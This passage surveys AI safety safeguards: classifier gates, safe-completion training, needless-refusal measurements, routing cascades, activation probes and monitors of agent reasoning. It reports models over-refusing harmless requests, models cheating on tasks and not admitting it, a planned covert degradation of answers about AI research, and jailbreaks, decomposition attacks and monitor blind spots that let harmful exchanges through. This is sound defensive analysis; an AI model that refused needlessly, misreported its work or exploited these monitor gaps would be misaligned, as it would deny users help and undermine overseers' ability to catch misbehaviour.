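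Whether refusals fell, and by how much, depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% it published for the original classifiers. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third, and the final system refuses more traffic than either of the two systems before it. The systems guarded different models, so some of these differences may come from differences in traffic.

The evidence that the last step made the gate more robust is weak. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the first system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. It is somewhat more reassuring that nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, since experts outside the bounty programme had found such strategies against the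 cascade.

A gate can also fail for reasons unrelated to its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through, so they recommend testing the system end to end.

### Training the model to give a limited answer

Developers have traditionally trained models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this approach can be brittle. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to". Like a classifier that relies on a shortcut, o3 reacted more to the wording than to what the answer would contain.

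OpenAI's alternative, which it first used in GPT-5, is safe-completion training. It judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- a limited answer without operational details, if only some of the content is dangerous
- a refusal with a short reason and safer alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

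In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each response according to

reward = h × s

The safety score s and the helpfulness score h both run from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the policy gets an s of 1, and a serious violation gets 0. A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores rules out serious violations but can still make a small one worthwhile. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A limited answer that scores 0.6 and 1 has a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over both. But a more detailed answer with a minor violation might score 0.9 and 0.7, for a slightly higher reward of 0.63.

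Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment, they trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on others, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, as one might expect from a reward that allows small violations.

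On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, and concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are better evidence that users with legitimate questions got more help.

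Human reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its share of responses with the worst safety rating was a third lower.

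The largest reduction in severity comes from a less controlled comparison, between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The researchers graded 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as able to cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe-completion training may not explain the whole difference.

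The approach did not make every GPT-5 model safer in every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster model, gpt-5-main, handled requests for illicit help better than GPT-4o but did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the exploitation failures by hand and judged them low in severity.

A developer can also keep a firm refusal boundary and improve only the wording of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering the model towards explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives.

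### Needless refusal

Most benchmarks report a single refusal rate, which doesn't show whether the model or a separate classifier refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) separates the two using the status codes that providers return. In August 2026, six models received 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, which label 5,914 of them as harmless. The table shows results for four of the models. Claude Opus 5 was the only one whose provider's classifier blocked a substantial share of prompts.

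| Benchmark | Blocked by Opus 5's classifier | Refused by Opus 5 | Refused by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| PHTest (harmless part) | 3.3% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 13.0% | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
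| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

The classifier accounted for 50.1% of Opus 5's refusals overall and a larger share on the harmless prompts, where it blocked 517 and the model itself refused about 320. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as having among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model, and Jordan's results are compatible with that. But a test of the model alone would miss most of the needless refusals its users encounter.

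Ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer refusals than these prompts, and some blocks may reflect disagreements about policy. Results also depend on the benchmark's age. Current models rarely refuse anything on the older XSTest but still differ widely on FalseReject.

Simple counting methods can also give the wrong refusal rate. When Jordan searched for typical refusal phrases at the start of each answer, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8% of prompts. The rate fell to 20.9% when two language models judged the full answers, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the language models' judgments gave 11.5%.

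Models for other media can refuse far more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio language models on harmless spoken requests that sound harmful, and the average refusal rate reached 66.2% for Gemini-2.5. Adding a written description of the background lowered the rate for every model, so some of these refusals probably came from missing context.

Training a generator to refuse more malicious requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but was also more likely to refuse needlessly.

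A developer can change this balance without retraining the main model if the classifier is separate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms but preferred them to delaying the model or risking its use in a biological attack. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" set off the classifier. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

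Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology queries triggered the safeguard about 85% less often. Everyday health questions benefited most. Anthropic still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and drug development, where the same request can serve medicine or weapons research. Those refusals are deliberate, so a more accurate classifier would not remove them.

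### What happens when a gate is wrong

A user whom a classifier wrongly blocks may not know why. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that its checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The flagged text also stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests in some categories even if it blocks them before the model writes anything, so it can charge a legitimate user for a request it blocked by mistake.

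A refusal from the model is easier to contest, because the user can ask why or supply more context. It is also less predictable. Jordan took the refused prompts that came from outside the harmful benchmarks and resubmitted each one four times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of them got a mixture of refusals and answers, or 22% to 35% under a looser counting rule. Some users can therefore get past a needless refusal by asking again.

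When a classifier misses a harmful exchange, the user receives whatever the model wrote, so the damage depends on the model. If the model has learned to leave out operational details, the leaked answer may be of little use. The attack can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that had defeated earlier classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. They still regard such attacks as a concern, because the size of the loss varies and a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

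A partial answer can mislead a user who thinks it is complete. Suppose a technician asks how to store two reactive chemicals, and the model withholds the temperature at which they explode because the figure could help an attacker. If the answer reads like a complete list of precautions, the technician may store the chemicals in a room that is too warm. A bare refusal would have sent the technician to another source. OpenAI's helpfulness scale rewards useful partial answers, but it doesn't measure whether users notice what is missing.

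When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in the documentation that the model would give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, and that users would not see this happening. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or benchmark it fairly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed the policy soon after the launch.

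thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. An invisible safeguard could cover a narrower set of requests and raise few false alarms. Anthropic conceded that this was the wrong trade-off. Even with few false alarms, the people affected could not have known to rephrase the question or use another model. Under the revised policy, Anthropic tells users whenever it flags such a request, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it.

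## Routers and escalation

Claude Fable 5's classifiers act as a router when they flag a request and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it. Besides allowing or refusing a request, as a gate does, a router can send it to a weaker model or a more careful check. The best option depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Routing as a decision under cost

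Suppose a harmful answer does 1,000 units of damage if the strong model writes it and 200 if a weaker model does. A legitimate user loses 1 unit by getting the weaker model's answer and 5 units by getting a refusal. If p is the probability that the request is malicious, the expected losses are:

- strong model: 1000p
- weaker model: 200p + (1 − p)
- refusal: 5(1 − p)

The strong model is best when p is below about 0.12%, the weaker model is best when p is between about 0.12% and 2%, and refusal is best when p is above about 2%.

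This only works if the weaker model is less dangerous. If its harmful answers did 950 units of damage, it would never be the best choice, and the router should refuse everything above about 0.5%. A developer who replaces the fallback model with a more capable one therefore has to check that falling back to it still makes sense.

The decision to send an exchange to a more careful check is similar. The check is worth running if p × R × D is greater than c, where R is the check's recall, D is the damage it would prevent and c is its cost. If it costs one cent, catches 90% of harmful exchanges and prevents $10 of damage each time, it is worth running when p is above 0.11%. If it prevents $1,000 of damage, the limit drops to 0.0011%, which is below a base rate of 0.01%, so even an average exchange would be worth checking. All of these limits assume calibrated probabilities, which an operator may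 not have a few months after launch.

### Cost and recall of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap check examines all traffic and escalates a share e of it to a costly check. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose a first check runs on every exchange and escalates 5% of them to a second check that uses 100 times as much compute. If the first check uses 1 unit, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange, compared with 100 for running the second check on everything. The second check accounts for five of the six units, so halving the escalation rate would save 2.5 units, while reducing the first check's compute to zero would save only 1.

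The cascade catches a harmful exchange only if both checks flag it:

recall = P(cheap check flags) × P(costly check flags, given that the cheap one did)

If the two checks miss harmful exchanges independently, the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%. Out of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, the first check escalates about 50,000, including 98 of the harmful ones, and the second check catches 88 of those. A perfect second check would catch all 98, but the other two would never reach it, so the cascade's recall can't exceed 98%.

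The 98% is an average over many kinds of harmful exchange, and an attacker can do better than that average by finding a wording that gets past the first check and reusing it. Those exchanges then don't reach the second check.

### Shared misses and shared false alarms

If m is the share of harmful exchanges that both checks would miss, the cascade's recall is

R₁ + R₂ − 1 + m

If the first check in a cascade has a recall of 98% and the second 90%, the cascade's recall is between 88% and 90%, depending on how much their misses overlap. More overlap raises recall, because more of the exchanges the first check misses are ones the second would have missed anyway. When either of two guards can block an exchange on its own, more overlap lowers recall. Overlap matters more in a cascade when the first check is weak. If that check's recall were 80%, the cascade would catch 72% of harmful exchanges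 if the misses were independent and 80% if they overlapped as much as possible.

Shared false alarms can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the costly check would wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, or about 10,000 in a million. If its false alarms are independent of the cheap check's, only about 500 of those exchanges reach it. If the cheap check flags all of them too, the costly check still raises all 10,000 false alarms. The real number is probably in between, since both checks are likely to flag a harmless question about toxins.

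### Encoders compared with model judges

A recall of 98% is hard for a small classifier to reach. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders could replace language models as judges of harmful responses. They fine-tuned two sizes of the Ettin encoder on data drawn from 563,216 pairs of prompts and responses. The responses came from 16 language models under four kinds of attack, and seven automated judges labeled them by majority vote. The encoders were then tested on 42,899 new examples from two other benchmarks.

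| Judge | Harmful examples missed | Precision | Share of examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 42.2% | 51.9% | 4.8% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 14.6% | 30.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 65.8% | 44.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a judging prompt | 0.6% | 19.0% | 25.1% |

Both encoders missed fewer harmful examples than Llama Guard 4, but three of the prompted judges had a higher F1 than either encoder. If the larger encoder were the first check in a cascade, the cascade's recall could be at most 85.4% at this threshold. A developer could raise that limit by lowering the threshold, but more examples would then be escalated.

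The test labels are a serious weakness because only the prompts were labelled, not the responses. If a model refuses a harmful prompt, the example can still count as harmful, and a judge that correctly passes the refusal is scored as missing harm. The reported figures also seem inconsistent with prompt labels. Multiplying a judge's flag rate by its precision and dividing by its recall gives the share of examples labelled harmful, which is between 4% and 5% here. That share should be far higher, because both benchmarks were built to test for harm and most of their prompts ask for something harmful. The miss rates are probably better for comparing these judges with one another than for predicting how any of them would perform in deployment.

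The training labels are also unreliable. The seven judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, a measure of agreement among several raters on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the judges used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and their pairwise agreement was only 0.03. An operator who puts a language model at the end of a cascade is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, and the prompt may affect that definition more than the choice of model does.

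When the test set was limited to examples on which the judges largely agreed, the smaller encoder's F1 rose from 54.7% to 80.0%, and the larger one's reached 89.4%. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels are the main problem. But excluding disputed examples also removes many of the hard ones, which a router needs to recognise.

### Harm spread over several turns

One attack, decomposition, splits a harmful request into four questions that look harmless and then asks the model to combine the answers. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of these cases. Jeon and colleagues point out that the encoders received only the last question and response, not the earlier turns.

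The limited input can't be the whole explanation, because the larger encoder received the same input and missed only 11.6%. It also flagged examples almost three times as often, which may account for some of its lower miss rate. The seven judges also agreed least on decomposition, with a kappa of 0.095, so sending these cases to a language model doesn't guarantee a reliable answer.

### How much a cascade saves

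A cascade runs a first check on every item and escalates a fraction e to a second check that needs more compute. If the two checks use c₁ and c₂ of compute per item, the cascade uses c₁/c₂ + e of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. The ratio c₁/c₂ varies widely between studies. On the same machine, the smaller Ettin encoder processed 244.8 items a second, about 187 times as many as Llama Guard 4, which processed 1.31. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, found that their encoder had up to 16 times the throughput of guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Its average F1 on prompts was 87.7%, less than two points below the best of those guards.

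The advantage was much smaller in one test in *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), where the paper's encoder took 0.020 seconds per request and the 8-billion-parameter guard YuFeng-XGuard took 0.051. With 5% of traffic escalated, a cascade would take about 6% as much time as the larger model alone at the first of the three ratios, 11% at the second and 44% at this one.

Minko and colleagues also built a cascade from these two models and tested it on a multilingual benchmark. The cascade escalated an item whenever the encoder's confidence fell below a threshold.

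| System | Prompts escalated | F1 on prompts | Responses escalated | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | – | 66.2% | – | 49.1% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4% | 35% | 65.0% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1% | 58% | 70.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | – | 85.8% | – | 79.2% |

At the higher threshold, the average time per prompt would be 0.020 + 0.62 × 0.051, or about 0.052 seconds. That is no faster than YuFeng-XGuard alone, and the F1 is almost five points lower. The cascade would probably do better on live traffic, because most of it is easy and the encoder would escalate less. The encoder also gains a lot from processing many requests together. Still, an operator should measure the escalation rate before assuming that a cascade saves time.

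### OpenAI's topic classifier and Safety Reasoner

The first check in OpenAI's cascades is easier than judging whether content is dangerous. For biology, a fast classifier decides only whether the content is about biology. If it is, Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning guard, decides whether it is dangerous. Presenting a weapons question as vaccine research doesn't help an attacker evade the first check, because the question is still about biology, but a cipher might. The drawback is that harmless biology content, such as students' homework, also goes to the slower check.

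OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision for the topic classifier, and 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision for the reasoning monitor. The product of the two recalls, about 80%, is not the system's recall, because they were measured on different kinds of conversations. The topic classifier's figure is for biology conversations in general, most of them presumably harmless. The monitor's test was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.

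The system scans the user's messages, the model's tool calls and the final answer, so it may catch an answer after missing the prompt. OpenAI reviewed 60 successful jailbreaks of the model from one red-teaming campaign and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and that the other two weren't violations. But the UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer.

The cybersecurity version did worse on precision. OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex reports these results:

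| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Above 90% | Not given |
| Reasoning monitor, user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning monitor, model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the monitor's flags on responses were wrong. The test again used hard cases, so this doesn't measure precision on live traffic, where harmless exchanges are easier to classify but also far more common. Red-teamers also got past the monitor, finding six jailbreaks in 1,375 hours that worked on all six test requests.

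### Choosing which model answers

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router meant mainly to improve quality. OpenAI says the router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and what the user asks for, such as "think hard about this". The router keeps learning from how often users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct.

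The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that the router had been broken for part of the day, which made the model seem much less capable. Users noticed quickly because the answers were worse. If a safety router failed by sending dangerous requests to the strongest model, the people making those requests wouldn't complain, because they would be getting what they wanted. User preferences are therefore a poor signal for training a safety router.

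A quality router can also affect safety. OpenAI says its biology checks cover all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning models, so the router's choice of model may determine which checks a conversation goes through.

Claude Fable 5 uses routing mainly for safety. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8. If the true figure was 4% and one session in a thousand was malicious, 97.5% of the fallbacks would affect legitimate users even if the classifiers caught every malicious session. That share would be hard to defend if the classifiers refused these requests outright.

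OpenAI moved away from routing for cybersecurity. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it used signals about each user to decide whose requests should go to a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, says the company no longer does this and instead blocks individual messages in some settings and takes action against accounts in others. Wrongly blocking a message interrupts one request, while the earlier approach could give a wrongly flagged user worse answers to everything.

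### What a generator adds as a router

A request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from its owner or from an intruder. Earlier messages may suggest which, for example if the user described a test lab or asked how to avoid a particular company's security staff. A generator can apply a written policy to these details and choose among several responses. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner this way, sorting outputs into a detailed taxonomy to decide how the system should respond.

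Some of the generator's advantage comes from seeing more of the conversation. The encoders in the Ettin comparison didn't receive the earlier turns, and Minko and colleagues trained theirs on inputs of at most 384 tokens, a few hundred words. A fair test would give the classifier the same turns as the generator. An activation probe can also use the whole conversation without generating any text, because the guarded model has already processed it. The added context can also mislead a generator, since an attacker can easily invent a test lab like one a real security tester would describe.

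A generator also adds delay, which falls mostly on the escalated requests. If a score takes 0.07 seconds, a written judgment takes ten, and 5% of requests are escalated, the two together add only about 0.6 seconds per request on average, but one request in twenty is delayed by more than ten seconds. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI limits this delay in GPT-5.6 with classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes. If they detect a likely problem, the answer pauses until a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

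A router is more likely to make an inconsistent choice at some point in a long conversation. If it makes a fresh decision at every turn, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly choosing the weaker model, the chance of at least one wrong switch in 40 turns is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. A classifier's errors are probably less so, because it tends to give successive turns of a conversation similar scores, while a generator that samples its reasoning adds randomness. A single switch halfway through a programming task can leave a weaker model working on code it would not have written.

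### When users aren't told

On 12 February 2026, a paying user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, according to their post on the forum Hacker News, *Ask HN* (2026). A bug had reportedly caused OpenAI's system to wrongly flag some users for suspected cyber abuse.

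A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's plan to add notifications about rerouting throughout Codex, with a link to its programme for verified security users. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, users got a notice when Codex rerouted them and could report a mistake. It still describes rerouting to GPT-5.2, so OpenAI may have kept that arrangement for some Codex users after dropping it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

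Silent rerouting also hides the classifier's mistakes from the operator. A user who thinks the strong model gave a poor answer will complain about that model, if at all, so the operator won't count the complaint as a false positive for the classifier. Anyone running a benchmark may publish the weaker model's score under the stronger model's name. A careful user can find out if the logs record which model wrote each answer, as the Codex logs did, but most people never read them.

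When OpenAI temporarily revokes access to its cybersecurity models, its API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI's developer documentation. A program can detect that code and alert someone, but it probably wouldn't detect a switch to a weaker model. Even with the error code, a false alarm about one user can affect others. If a company hasn't given each user a separate identifier, suspicious activity by one of them can cut off the whole organisation.

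## Monitors and reviewers

Gates and routers mostly decide about one request at a time. A monitor may have to follow an AI agent through hours of work and alert someone if, for example, the agent deletes files the user wanted to keep. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect. It uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

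Some monitors are activation probes, which compute a score from the watched model's internal states. Others are language models that read a record of an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and write a judgment. They need far more computation than probes and miss different things.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes without any misuse, so a high score from a probe is a reason to look more closely at a conversation but doesn't show that anyone has broken a rule.

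The researchers took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B and compared six ways of turning them into one score. An attention probe did best overall. It calculates a weighted average over the tokens:

f = Σ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σ exp(q·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ stands for the activations at token j, and the probe learns the vectors q and v. The value v·xⱼ measures how high-stakes a token looks, and exp(q·xⱼ) determines the token's weight. In one prompt, "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" had the largest weights, so the probe rated the prompt low-stakes.

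GPT-4o wrote the probe's training examples, and the tests used six other datasets, most of them real text. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, so a random high-stakes item scored higher than a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. The probe performed about as well as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It needed roughly a millionth of their computation, assuming the monitored model had already computed the activations.

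The probe did much worse when false positives were limited to 1%, catching 43% of high-stakes items, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false alarms affect users directly. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers removed ambiguous items from the test sets. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by matching GPT-4o's labels even where they were wrong, although human annotators mostly agreed with them.

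As few as 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data improved the probe noticeably. With more examples, the probe overtook the best prompted language model. The language models did not get the same extra training, so this comparison favours the probe. The result is still encouraging for an operator who can label a few dozen real conversations.

Like the text classifiers discussed earlier, the probe had learned some shortcuts. It rated a question about leaving through an "emergency exit" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of serious prompts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the monitored model may misinterpret the intent of a joke. If so, a probe on that model will make the same mistake, while a separate language model might not.

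The researchers also combined the probe with a language model. They sent the model the items whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. This worked well on their test sets, where half the items were high-stakes and the median fell near the decision threshold. But it could fail badly on live traffic. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the middle 20% of scores would contain almost none of them, and nearly all the extra computation would go to ordinary conversations. An operator would need to send the model the items that scored closest to the decision threshold instead.

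### Why long prompts are hard for probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. A user might put one harmful sentence next to several code libraries.

A probe that simply averages its token scores fails on long prompts with few harmful tokens, because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

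Using the highest-scoring token avoids this but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in ten million gets a very high score by chance, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 9% for a prompt of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. A harmful passage keeps its high score however long the prompt is, and a single odd token usually has less effect because it is averaged with its neighbours. Anthropic's gate probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens for a similar reason.

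| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 10.1% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
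| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |

The attention probe is nearly useless on long prompts here, although it was the best design in the high-stakes study. The tasks probably explain the difference, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole text, while a single sentence can turn a harmless prompt into an attack. When its training included long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of the attacks in them, but training cost 22 times as much.

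Even with a better design, the selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5% of attacks that another model had reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the reworded attacks but raised about twice as many false alarms as the probe on harmless security questions.

Combining the probe and the language model can help because they make different mistakes. In the researchers' cascade, the probe alone classifies prompts when its score is clearly low or high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash handles the prompts in between. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either component alone, though these estimates are very uncertain. The error rate weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so an operator with other priorities might prefer a different design. The work informed the probes Google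 now uses in Gemini.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI first deployed activation classifiers, or probes, with GPT-5.6 as part of its safeguards against high-risk misuse, including cyber misuse. Probes take little compute to run, but OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. They also detect only what their developers thought to train them for. The DeepMind study covers prompts, not what an agent does afterwards, so it provides little evidence of how well a probe would catch an agent that misbehaves on an innocent task.

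### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

Like a reasoning guard, a reading monitor can follow written instructions, so it doesn't need a separate training set for each kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra compares the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for.

The computation a monitor needs depends on how often it checks. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens to the record. Checking the whole record once at the end covers 200,000 tokens, while checking it after every step covers 10.1 million in total, about 50 times as many. Storing intermediate results can avoid much of the repeated work. A monitor can also check only the latest steps, but it may miss misbehaviour that becomes clear only in combination with earlier steps.

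OpenAI tests monitorability by having one model do a task and another answer a question about what it did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint and ask whether it influenced the answer. In others, they ask which steps the model took, or whether its code cheats the tests it is supposed to pass. The score combines recall R with the false positive rate F:

g-mean² = R × (1 − F)

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and flags 20% of good behaviour scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all items at random scores 0.25.

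Like accuracy on a balanced test set, this score does not account for how rare misbehaviour is. It ranks a monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate (0.86) above one with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate (0.60), although the first would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms on live traffic.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to a model's reasoning did substantially better than those with access only to its actions and final outputs. They also generally did better when the model wrote more reasoning. However, actions are enough when the misbehaviour is blatant. When the company instructed Astra to break into a decoy system, a monitor with the full record detected every successful break-in.

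Subtler misbehaviour is harder to recognise from a model's actions alone. If a model does poor work on a research task, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Its written reasoning can sometimes show which was the case.

A monitor can also misjudge reasoning it receives in full. Some of OpenAI's false alarms came from models that tried a suspicious shortcut while coding and later removed it. In another test, a monitor that received only the reasoning couldn't tell that the user had approved an action in a later message. Some apparent errors in that test were disagreements between the monitor and the grader about which action needed approval, so the measured error rates partly reflect unclear rules.

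Monitors outside the company may receive less of the record than those inside it. During AISI's tests of Astra, summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing for up to 80% of some long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A customer who relies on those summaries to monitor an agent could have the same problem.

### How long written reasoning will remain useful

A monitor can use a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down in a form that others can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures this with two quantities. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A language model rates both. The paper reports high monitorability in several leading models in October 2025, but says the method should supplement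 tests with models that try to avoid detection, not replace them.

More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI found that monitors are substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from that of earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

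OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

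Misbehaviour doesn't always show up in a model's written reasoning, even when the model isn't trying to hide it. AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as completing a task in an unintended or unauthorised way. Every model tested attempted to cheat, often without writing any reasoning about it, and models did not reliably admit it when asked. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

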